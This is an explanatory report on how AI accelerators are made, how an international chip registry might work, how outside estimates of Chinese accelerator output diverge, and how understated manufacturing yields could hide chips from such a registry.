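# Undeclared production of AI accelerators at chip fabs and packaging lines

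## How is an AI accelerator made, and when would it enter a registry?

An AI accelerator is a finished, packaged chip that companies use to train and run AI models. It consists of one or more logic dies, which do the computing, joined to memory, which stores the data they work on. A die is a rectangular piece of silicon cut from a larger disc called a wafer. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, and nobody can copy them like software. Several researchers who have considered an international agreement on AI have therefore proposed a registry that would record every accelerator's identity, owner and location and be open to the parties or to an international body.

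Such a registry stays accurate only if new accelerators are entered into it. Undeclared production means making accelerators that never reach the registry, at either a declared site or a hidden one. China is the main case because it is building its own supply chain. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators, SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, makes a growing share of their logic dies, and CXMT, its largest memory manufacturer, is expanding its output of the memory they need. Whether a state in that position could keep a meaningful number of accelerators out of the registry depends first on the order in which the parts are made, because that order determines when anyone can count them.

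### From blank wafer to server

A fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) starts with a blank disc, normally 300 millimetres across. Over about three months, its machines add, pattern and etch layers until the disc carries a grid of identical rectangles, called dies. A fab's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers it begins to process each month. Wafers are easy to count and identify at this stage, since they normally carry a laser-marked code and the fab's software tracks each one from machine to machine so that engineers can trace faults. The fab holds the wafer, but the customer owns the design on it. Nobody can count the accelerators yet, because an unknown number of the dies will be defective. The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, contains two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, according to the research group Epoch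 AI. Roughly 140 dies of that size fit on a wafer, enough for at most 70 accelerators.

Wafer testing shows how many dies on a wafer work. A machine lowers fine needles onto each die's contacts, runs a series of electrical checks and stores a map of passes and failures. The share of dies that work is the yield; memory stacks and finished packages have their own yields. If the designer has provided for it, the tester can also burn an identifying number into microscopic fuses on each die while it is still part of the wafer. The fab or a specialised test company does this work, and at this stage its map is the only evidence of how many good dies exist. An outsider who did not watch the test has to trust the producer, who could report good dies as bad.

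A saw or a laser then cuts the wafer, which carries a code, into more than a hundred loose dies, each about two centimetres square. They all fit in a few trays. Failed dies go to scrap, and good ones go to a packaging plant or to a die bank, a store of finished but unpackaged logic dies. They can stay in the bank for a long time. Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of logic wafers and memory across 2024 and 2025 and used up much of this supply in its 2025 production, so a long delay between making the silicon and finishing the accelerator is not unusual.

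Meanwhile, a different company makes the memory. Most leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of vertical stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic die in the finished product. The memory maker processes and cuts its own wafers, builds and tests the stacks, and sells them individually, so it has a count of them and can mark each one if its customers want that. Not every accelerator needs HBM. Epoch AI infers from an image of the Ascend 950PR, one version of the Ascend 950, that its memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM and is probably closer to LPDDR, which is slower and cheaper.

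In advanced packaging, a plant places logic dies and memory stacks side by side, often on an interposer (a slice of silicon that carries thousands of very fine wires between them), and encloses them in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two large logic dies and eight memory stacks. The accelerator first physically exists at this plant, which may belong to neither the company that made the logic dies nor the one that designed them. A package is easy to count and to mark with a serial number on its lid, and that number can be linked to the numbers stored in the fuses of the dies inside.

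Next, in final test, the tester powers up each package, runs it hot and at full speed, rejects the failures and sorts the rest by performance. Packages that pass go to the designer or its customer as saleable products. A board maker mounts them on circuit boards with power supplies and network connections, and the boards go into servers. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, for example, links 384 Ascend accelerators across 16 racks. At this last stage, an accelerator has an owner and an address, and an inspector can count it by walking along the racks or querying the machine.

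### What the registry is for

The same accelerators can train a harmless model or a forbidden one, and the two look alike from the outside. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each accelerator keep occasional snapshots of the model it is training. Inspectors would need a complete list of accelerators so that they could pick some at random and check the snapshots against the owner's account of its training runs.

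Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want a registry for similar reasons. They write about accelerators with a built-in security processor that can report on, or limit, what the accelerator does. A registry would let inspectors look for tampering, let governments trace a violation to an owner, and make it harder to gather uncontrolled chips secretly into a large cluster. They also analyze a related check on newly made devices. If testers examine each device with probability *p*, the chance that they catch at least one of *n* compromised devices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they examine one device in a thousand and the batch contains a thousand compromised devices, that chance is 63%. For an accelerator missing from the registry, *p* is zero, so sampling cannot catch it, however many of its kind there are.

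Shavit proposes a "chip-owner directory" that begins at the fab. An international consortium of governments, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor production lines and count the output, for instance with continuous video of key machines. Shavit thought this manageable because in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or below, which efficient training chips require. A chain of custody would then track each wafer, and the dies cut from it, through dicing and packaging to the final owner. If any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. The consortium would enter a chip's unique number in the directory only when the chip reached its final owner, under that owner's name. Owners would then report resales and breakages, inspectors would use their random samples to check the directory, and a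 large unexplained loss would trigger an investigation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of the available methods, includes much the same two tools. Firms would document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain, and inspectors would use cameras, inventory audits and staff interviews to check fabs for unauthorised production.

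Shavit cautions that the scheme works only as long as other countries can detect each new fab, which might be possible by tracking sales of lithography machines, the equipment that prints the circuit patterns. Shavit also notes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of suitable chips by 2023, and governments may never locate some of them. A registry that starts at the fab would not cover these chips.

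### Choosing the registration point

The registration point is the production step at which an accelerator enters the registry. Four steps are plausible, and the later the step, the more can go missing before registration.

| Registration point | What the entry records | What can escape before it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | The wafer's code and the design on it | Wafers the fab never reports |
| Die | The number of each die that passed wafer test | Also good dies that the producer lists as scrap |
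| Package | The serial number of each accelerator | Also dies from a die bank, or dies that go to an undeclared packaging line |
| Server | The accelerator with its owner and address | Also finished accelerators in storage, in transit or in an undeclared data centre |

The wafer is an awkward unit to register, even though the evidence above seems to favor it. A registered wafer could yield anywhere between zero and 70 Ascend 950s, so the entry is of little use to an inspector who wants to sample accelerators. A line that prints Ascend dies can also print phone processors, so the registry would have to record which design each wafer carries, and chip companies guard that information closely. Registering dies instead would give firmer numbers, but it would let outsiders see wafer-test results and hence the producer's yield, which is also a commercial secret.

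The package is the natural unit for a registry because one package is one accelerator, which is what companies buy and sell and what an agreement would want to limit. Registering accelerators at the server intrudes least on manufacturing, and it is the only option left for those already in use. Aarne and Petrie expect that a census of existing chips could reach very high coverage fairly easily, since a small number of large companies hold most of them in a limited number of data centres. Some proposed controls also start at this stage. For example, the chip-use article of a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for continuous on-site verification of all chip use at declared sites. Such checks cannot detect an accelerator that never arrives at a declared site.

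The term "registration point" covers two steps that Shavit's design in effect separates. Counting starts with the wafer, and the entry under an owner's name comes last, when there is an owner to name. That order seems right, because a late entry does little harm if inspectors can draw up a material balance for every plant on the way, checking that what entered the plant equals what left it, plus stock and recorded losses. Without these balances, a registry that begins at packaging depends on the producer's own account of every earlier step.

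### The routes to undeclared production

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, works through a hypothetical agreement under which each state reports the location, specifications and unique identifiers of its most advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them. Baker finds three ways to produce chips secretly under such an agreement:

- A state could declare its chip-making machines truthfully and under-report what they produce.
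- It could install undeclared machines at a fab it has declared.
- It could run a fab it has not declared at all.

Undeclared production involves accelerators that were never in a registry. Baker deals separately with keeping a registry accurate when chips that a state has reported later disappear from a data centre, a lorry, or a disposal plant whose operator falsely claims to have melted them down.

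An earlier registration point mainly helps against under-reporting, because it leaves fewer steps at which output can be diverted before it is counted. It helps much less against extra machines hidden behind a partition wall, and not at all against a fab the inspectors don't know about. Finding hidden machines or an unknown fab takes searches and intelligence work.

### Why a chipmaking state is not a smuggler

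Most of the practical experience with missing accelerators comes from smuggling. Aarne and Petrie observe that when the United States redrew its export rules in October 2023, the new definitions seem to have covered the right chips, and widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. But a smuggler has to get accelerators from someone else. The manufacturer keeps sales records and usually has good reason to show them to its own government, which can search premises, fine companies and imprison people. A smuggled accelerator therefore leaves a discrepancy between the manufacturer's accurate records and someone else's false ones.

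In a state with its own chipmaking, there may be no honest set of records. The government that signs the agreement also regulates the fab, may own part of it, and may be the customer for the hidden accelerators. Aarne and Petrie concede that governments may be able to induce companies under their jurisdiction to falsify records. Shavit's custody rule has the same problem. It makes the last holder responsible if a tray of dies vanishes between the fab and the packaging plant, which works against a careless company because a regulator enforces it. If the regulator arranged the disappearance, other governments have to impose any penalty, and they will need evidence that did not come from the state they suspect.

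China's reliance on foreign parts has provided some evidence of that kind, but this evidence is becoming scarcer. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025, found logic dies from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Those parts were first recorded in the books of companies outside China. The Ascend 950 probably depends far more on SMIC, and in Epoch AI's model the stockpile of foreign parts runs out during 2026. Once the logic comes from SMIC and the memory from CXMT, the only foreign records left to check a Chinese declaration against will be those for imported machines and materials.

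A Chinese chip company might hide output from Beijing as well as from inspectors, in which case the Chinese regulator would be on the inspectors' side. But a registry that worked only if the regulator cooperated would not reassure Washington, and Beijing would have the same doubts about fabs on American soil. Shavit uses a term from cryptography, "covert adversary", for the party that inspectors have to plan for, which would gain from cheating but will cheat only if it can go on looking compliant. Inspectors therefore have to make discovery likely enough that the state would rather not try, but they do not have to make undeclared production impossible.

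### The diplomatic position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no international registry of accelerators is operating, and no agreement in force requires one. The designs above are proposals by researchers.

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI twice during the autumn. At their Washington summit in late September, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the White House now prefers that term to "artificial intelligence") to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what notice each side would have to give the other.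 Perhaps one government could one day use it to ask about a suspicious factory, but the announcement does not oblige the other to declare its factories or count what they make.

The second meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, brought a registry no closer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also mentioned an understanding on basic guardrails, without saying what they were. Chips came up as a trade dispute. Ng (2026),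 in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips, and the dispute was unresolved when the leaders parted. It is about what the United States will sell to China, whereas a registry would raise the question of what China makes for itself. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either president brought that up.

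Specialists have at least begun to work on verification between the United States and China. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and colleagues. The paper draws on past cooperation to explore the possibilities and limits of joint work on checking AI commitments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

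## How many accelerators can China make, and how well do outsiders know?

No foreign inspector counts accelerators in Chinese plants, so outsiders have to estimate the country's output from leaks, company filings, teardowns and supply-chain models. Published figures for Huawei alone in 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000, partly because analysts counted different things. The remaining difference matters for a registry, because a government without access to the plants could check a Chinese declaration only against estimates like these.

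### Processes and products

Export controls keep the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses out of China, so SMIC makes its most advanced logic dies with an older type of machine. It prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and leaves more room for error. The industry calls the resulting processes "7 nm-class", which refers to a generation of technology and no longer to a measurement on the chip. SMIC calls its established 7 nm process N+2 and a denser successor N+3. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators, and expects the next process, N+4, to be only about 20% denser than N+3.

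Huawei's Ascend 910B has one logic die. The 910C, which made up most of the 2025 output, has two of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 has two much smaller ones. Analysts compare accelerators in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022. On paper, a 910B is worth about a third of an H100, a 910C about three quarters and a 950 about half.

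Huawei's flagship chip has therefore become slower, judging by its specifications. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire took this as a possible sign that Chinese fabs were struggling. Epoch AI gives a compatible explanation, that Huawei probably chose smaller dies because it was moving production from TSMC to SMIC and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect.

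Huawei's 2025 roadmap scheduled the next product, the Ascend 960, for the fourth quarter of 2027. In September 2026, Huawei split it into two versions and moved one, the 960DT, up to the first quarter of 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, also mentions annual upgrades through 2029. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950, so the earlier date probably doesn't depend on a new generation of manufacturing. It also doesn't mean more accelerators, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted when it announced the change that supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei's Eric Xu still said that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's products in China, although the company conceded that statistics on Nvidia's share there are hard to collect (*Глава Huawei*, ServerNews,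 2026).

Several other Chinese companies design accelerators. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) counts about 904,000 H100-equivalents delivered by Chinese designers in total, a little over three quarters of them from Huawei. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had sold about 470,000 chips, equivalent to only about 70,500 H100s. Cambricon, a specialist designer, had sold 170,000, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s.

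Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than triple its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. To do so, it needs N+2 wafers from SMIC, which also supplies Huawei and makers of phone processors. MetaX, a smaller rival, says it began mass production of its C600 in May 2026 on an entirely domestic process. A registry that covered only Huawei's Ascend line would miss more than a fifth of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count.

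### How many wafers

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafer starts per month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calls this estimate conservative. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a SemiAnalysis model with a slightly higher figure for 2025, roughly 50,000.

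In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a much lower starting point. Its sources said China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of these chips a month and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) and Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) both relayed these figures. Some of Nikkei's sources mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030.

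Nikkei's figure covers the whole country, so it should be larger than an estimate for SMIC alone, but it is less than half as large. One possible reason is that capacity measures what the installed machines could start, while output measures what they finish, and a new line can run well below capacity for a long time. The sources agree more closely on China's future production than on its current production.

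SMIC's own accounts don't settle the matter because the total capacity they report combines all its processes and is converted to the older 8-inch wafer size. That total was 1.06 million wafers a month at the end of 2025, with 95.7% of it in use, according to Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*. A modern 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so 45,000 of them a month would be about a tenth of the total and 20,000 about a twenty-fifth.

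Other fabs add to the uncertainty. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei is also building its own fabs, which together could overtake SMIC within a year, according to reporting that Patel and colleagues cited in 2025.

The dispute over wafers makes little difference to estimates of finished accelerators. Suppose that SMIC starts 45,000 advanced wafers a month, prints 140 Ascend 950 dies on each, and one die in three works. If it made nothing else, it would have about 25 million good dies a year, enough for 12.6 million accelerators with two dies each. Starting 20,000 wafers a month would yield enough for 5.6 million. Both figures are far above any estimate of what Huawei produces, and Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues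 conclude that memory is the tighter limit. So even a perfect count of SMIC's wafer starts would give only a loose upper limit on accelerator output, unless the analyst also knew how many of those wafers carried Ascend designs.

### The estimates side by side

The lowest figure for 2025 comes from Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department. He testified on 12 June 2025 at a hearing on the budget of the bureau that runs American export controls (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Subcommittee Hearing Notice*, 2025). Representative Bill Huizenga asked him whether 200,000, a number Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had recently used, was the government's formal projection and whether it covered Huawei alone or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can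 Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the same number and Kessler's warning that China was catching up quickly.

Patel and colleagues called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark" and built their own estimate from the supply of dies and memory. In 2026, Epoch AI modelled each source of memory and estimated how many accelerators it could support. Bloomberg's September 2025 story, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, relied on people familiar with Huawei's plans. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* adds the die figure for 2025. McGuire started from the high end of the public estimates, assumed growth, and doubled the result for an "aggressive" case.

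Two more figures need care. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* repeats a report of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs for 2024. Feith's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which measures Huawei's 2026 output in units of Nvidia's B300.

| Year | Estimate for Huawei | Source and date | Method |
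|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 Ascend 910Bs | Epoch AI, earlier article | Repeats a report |
| 2024 | 507,000 units shipped | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Supply-chain model |
| 2025 | At or below 200,000 | Kessler, June 2025 | US government assessment |
| 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies across the line | Bloomberg, September 2025 | Anonymous sources |
| 2025 | 805,000 units, of which 653,000 are 910Cs | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Supply-chain model |
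| 2025 | 400,000 units; aggressive case 800,000 | McGuire, December 2025 | High end of public estimates, then doubled |
| 2025 | 800,000 units | Epoch AI, 2026 | Its own estimate |
| 2026 | About 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies across the line | Bloomberg, September 2025 | Anonymous sources |
| 2026 | 1 million units; aggressive case 2 million | McGuire, December 2025 | Growth from the 2025 figures |
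| 2026 | 1.5 million units, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, 2026 | Model of memory supply |
| 2026 | 1.5 million units shipped | Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI | Huawei's expectation |
| 2026 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | Institute for Progress, cited by Feith, June 2026 | Think-tank estimate |

ChinaTalk rates Nvidia's B200, a close relative of the B300, at about 2.5 H100s. Applying that ratio to the last row gives 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure for the same year. Every estimate is much smaller than Nvidia's output, which Epoch AI expects to reach 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

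### Why they differ

Much of the confusion comes from the word "chip", which can mean a die or a finished accelerator. Bloomberg's figure for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, and Epoch AI's is 1.5 million accelerators, each with two logic dies. Epoch AI's estimate therefore requires 3 million dies, while Bloomberg's dies would be enough for at most 800,000 such accelerators.

For 2025, the same conversion brings the sources' totals closer together. About 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of Bloomberg's million dies, and the other 400,000 dies could each go into a 910B, for a total of up to 700,000 accelerators. That is not far below the 805,000 of Patel and colleagues, but they count more than twice as many 910Cs.

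Figures also change as people repeat them. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators in 2025. SemiAnalysis's own article gives 805,000 for that year, and 250,000 to 300,000 for the 910Cs that China could complete in 2026 with domestic memory. McGuire seems to have attached the number to the wrong year, and so describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published its figure of 805,000 three months earlier. In the same article, McGuire applies Kessler's figure to all the AI chips China would make, although Kessler had said it covered Huawei's Ascends.

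Estimates also differ because some analysts count accelerators when they leave the factory and others when they reach customers. When output is growing fast, a difference of a few months moves many accelerators from one year to the next. Epoch AI, in estimating how many accelerators Huawei can make from domestic HBM, assumes that capacity figures give the rate reached at the end of each year and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate by three quarters.

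Kessler may also have used "capacity" to mean what China could make entirely from its own parts. The 200,000 figure is close to what SemiAnalysis later forecast for 2026 on domestic memory alone, but nothing in the reported exchange confirms this reading. The origin of the silicon is also disputed, because TSMC had made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for a Huawei front company. McGuire thought SMIC might have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Lutnick in December that it was far from clear that China could make the 910C at scale, "or even at all". Patel and colleagues, by contrast, expected SMIC to produce a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, more than could be completed with the available memory.

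Assumed yields explain less of the spread in estimates of finished units, at least at the packaging stage. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. According to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that about 75% of 910Cs did. For a million sets of dies, the difference is 50,000 accelerators.

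The higher estimates for 2025 look more credible because they rest on a detailed account of the parts Huawei had obtained. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share inputs. Epoch AI takes its figures for Chinese memory capacity from SemiAnalysis, and ChinaTalk takes its Ascend totals from Epoch AI. The matching estimates for 2026 from Epoch AI and the Wall Street Journal are not fully independent either. Epoch AI bases half of its 1.5 million units on a press report of how many 950PRs Huawei planned to ship, so both totals depend partly on Huawei's plans.

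Several sources of these numbers have a stake in them. Kessler was speaking for the department that enforces the export controls, and McGuire and Feith present Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls work. Huawei has customers to reassure, so it has reason to make its output sound high. The figures may still be accurate, but a government would want better ones when deciding whether to accuse another of cheating.

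### Looking for a missing batch

A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, estimates China's computing power from what its AI companies need. It allows about 128,000 H100-equivalents for a dedicated training cluster. A state that wanted a secret cluster of that size would need roughly 250,000 Ascend 950s, or about 15% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. An outside analyst would have to know Huawei's annual output to within about 15% to notice that those chips were missing. The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. For 2026, McGuire's and Epoch AI's central estimates differ by 500,000 units, twice as many as the secret cluster would need.

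The batch would be even harder to detect at the fab. If one die in three works, making it would take about 900 wafers a month for a year, or 2% of the capacity that Patel and colleagues attribute to SMIC at the end of 2025. Their figure differs from Nikkei's by more than 25 times that number of wafers. The state would also have to obtain memory for these accelerators, which may be the harder part.

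The best evidence that outsiders can estimate China's computing power is that ChinaTalk's two articles, prepared independently, both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for all the computing power China can use, including smuggled accelerators and those it rents abroad. But the total in one of them, Corvino's, depends heavily on an assumed utilisation rate. The analysis finds a minimum need of 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that the whole fleet is only 20% utilised, a rate based partly on conversations. At 30%, the total would be about 1.9 million.

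ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude. It considers its count of domestic accelerators firmer than its figures for smuggling and foreign rentals, but its 90% range for that count still runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a difference large enough to cover four secret clusters.

Uncertainty of this size can also make an honest state look guilty. Suppose China truthfully registered 800,000 Ascends for 2026. An analyst who trusted Bloomberg's die count would find nothing wrong, while one who trusted Epoch AI would conclude that 700,000 accelerators were missing from the register. Neither could prove the other wrong without production records or a visit to the plants.

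Outside estimates would still be of some use against a very large lie. Had China registered only 200,000 Ascends for 2025, the work of Patel and colleagues would have given other governments good grounds to demand an explanation. But analysts might lose the sources they have relied on. ChinaTalk used company reports for its domestic figures, Bloomberg had insiders willing to talk, and Huawei publishes its roadmap. A government intent on cheating would keep the hidden accelerators out of all these sources, and Chinese customers who are already waiting for accelerators might not be suspicious of a slightly longer wait.

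Growth in production will probably make the problem worse. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. A cluster of 128,000 would be about 1% of that year's output, although by then a state might need a much larger cluster to gain anything from cheating.

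## How can production yields hide chips?

A chipmaker could keep logic dies out of a registry by reporting every wafer it starts but recording some of the good dies as failures. All fabs produce some failed dies, and a fab working at the limit of its equipment produces many. To catch this, inspectors would need to know what yield an honest chipmaker would report and what happened to the dies recorded as failures.

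### Predicting yield from the size of a die

The simplest yield model assumes that defects, such as specks of dust or breaks in a wire, fall on the wafer at random and that one defect is enough to ruin a die. If D is the defect density (the average number of defects per square centimetre) and A is the area of the die, the average die has D × A defects. To find the chance that a die has none, imagine dividing it into n squares so tiny that none has room for two defects. Each square contains a defect with probability DA/n, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − DA/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this expression approaches an exponential, which gives the yield Y:

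Y = exp(−D × A)

Engineers call this the Poisson model. Doubling the area of a die squares its yield, so 50% becomes 25%.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm². If 70% of these dies work, the defect density is about 0.26 per square centimetre, and only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same density. For a 400 mm² die, about the size of those in the Ascend 950, the formula gives a yield of 35%. However, the 70% figure is an assumption. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the yield of SMIC's phone processors between 50% and 70%. At 50%, the predicted yield for the 400 mm² die drops to 13%.

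Real defects tend to cluster, because a faulty machine damages some wafers more than others and particles often arrive together. For a given number of defects, clustering leaves more dies working, since several defects may hit a die that was already dead and spare its neighbours. Murphy's model allows for this by letting the defect density vary, with values near the average the most common:

Y = [(1 − exp(−DA)) / DA]²

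The negative binomial model instead has a parameter, α, for the strength of the clustering:

Y = (1 + DA/α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering, and with a very large α the formula reduces to the Poisson model. The Poisson model is good enough for small dies or where defects are independent. Murphy's model is a reasonable choice for a large die when an analyst knows only that the defect density varies. The negative binomial model usually fits best, but it requires enough wafer test maps to estimate α, which outsiders don't have.

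The models predict different yields for larger dies when each starts from the same 70% yield at 137 mm². The middle column is for a die the size of the one in the Ascend 910B and 910C.

| Model | 400 mm² | 666 mm² | 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| Murphy | 38% | 22% | 17% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 41% | 26% | 22% |

The Poisson model fits the reported yields of two TSMC-made chips well. CSIS gives a yield of roughly 41.5% for Nvidia's 2020 accelerator on TSMC's 7 nm process and over 90% for Apple's A12 phone processor, made there at about the same time. Nvidia's die measured about 826 mm² and Apple's about 83 mm². Given Nvidia's yield and the two die sizes, the model predicts a 92% yield for Apple's chip.

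Yields on SMIC's newest process may be harder to predict. The process prints its fine wiring in repeated passes that have to line up very precisely, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* warns that yield can collapse abruptly once the misalignment exceeds what the design tolerates. Such a fault can ruin every die on a wafer, and none of the three formulas accounts for it. A producer could therefore blame a month of low yield on misalignment, and an inspector with only a formula could not disprove the claim.

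### A worked example

A common way to estimate the number of dies on a wafer is to divide the wafer's area by the die's area and subtract an allowance for the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a 400 mm² die, this gives 143 dies.

Suppose a fab processes 10,000 such wafers a month, or 1.43 million dies, and its true yield is 35%. It makes about 500,000 good dies a month. If it declares a yield of 28%, it is reporting only about 400,000. The other 100,000 are enough for 50,000 two-die accelerators a month, if the state can also find packaging capacity and memory for them. In general, the number of hidden dies is the number of wafers times the number of dies per wafer times the difference between the true and declared yields.

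At that rate, the state would need five months to accumulate the 250,000 Ascend 950s for the secret cluster described earlier. If it could wait a year, it would need to understate its yield by only about three percentage points, or closer to four after packaging losses. Switching between the Poisson and negative binomial models alone changes the predicted yield for this die by six points.

An inspector could compare the declared yield with that of other products from the same line. Under the Poisson model, a 28% yield on a 400 mm² die implies a 65% yield on the Kirin phone die, whose true yield is 70%. The producer would therefore have to understate its phone yield as well, or explain why the line makes more defects on Ascends. Phones are sold openly, so their numbers are easier to check. But the inspector would need to know the phone yield to within a few percentage points, and the two products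 may differ in layout or use different versions of the process.

### Published yields for SMIC's large dies

Most of the published figures come from unnamed sources, and several are second-hand. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei had doubled the yield of its latest AI chips within a year, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025). *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* (Tsai and Li) identified the product as the 910C. Less than two weeks later, industry sources told CSIS that the report was wrong. *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S* (Lim, 2025) also noted this conflict.

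A forecast by the investment bank Morgan Stanley fell between the two. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took it from a snippet posted on social media. The only figure for Cambricon comes from Bloomberg, and Tom's Hardware repeated it. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) examined a phone processor made on the newer N+3 process and predicted low yields for large AI dies, but gave no number.

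| Die | Yield | Origin and date |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend, model not given | 20% | Financial Times, for early 2024 |
| Ascend 910C | Nearly 40%; target 60% | Financial Times, February 2025 |
| Ascend 910B | About 20% | Industry sources of CSIS, March 2025 |
| Ascend 910B | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 | Morgan Stanley, forecast made in 2025 |
| Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Bloomberg, late 2025 |

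The estimates differ by a factor of two for practically the same die in the same few weeks. Morgan Stanley assumed 7,000 wafers a month for 2025, mostly for Ascends, with 78 dies on each. At that volume, a 40% yield would give 109,000 more good dies a month than a 20% yield, slightly more than the fraud in the worked example.

The lower figure seems more likely for early 2025 because it fits the other evidence better. Under the Poisson model, a 70% yield for the phone processor implies 18% for the 910B's die, close to what CSIS heard. A 40% yield for the 910B's die would imply 83% for the phone processor, well above the range CSIS gives. But both of CSIS's figures come from the same kind of anonymous source, so they could both be wrong for the same reason.

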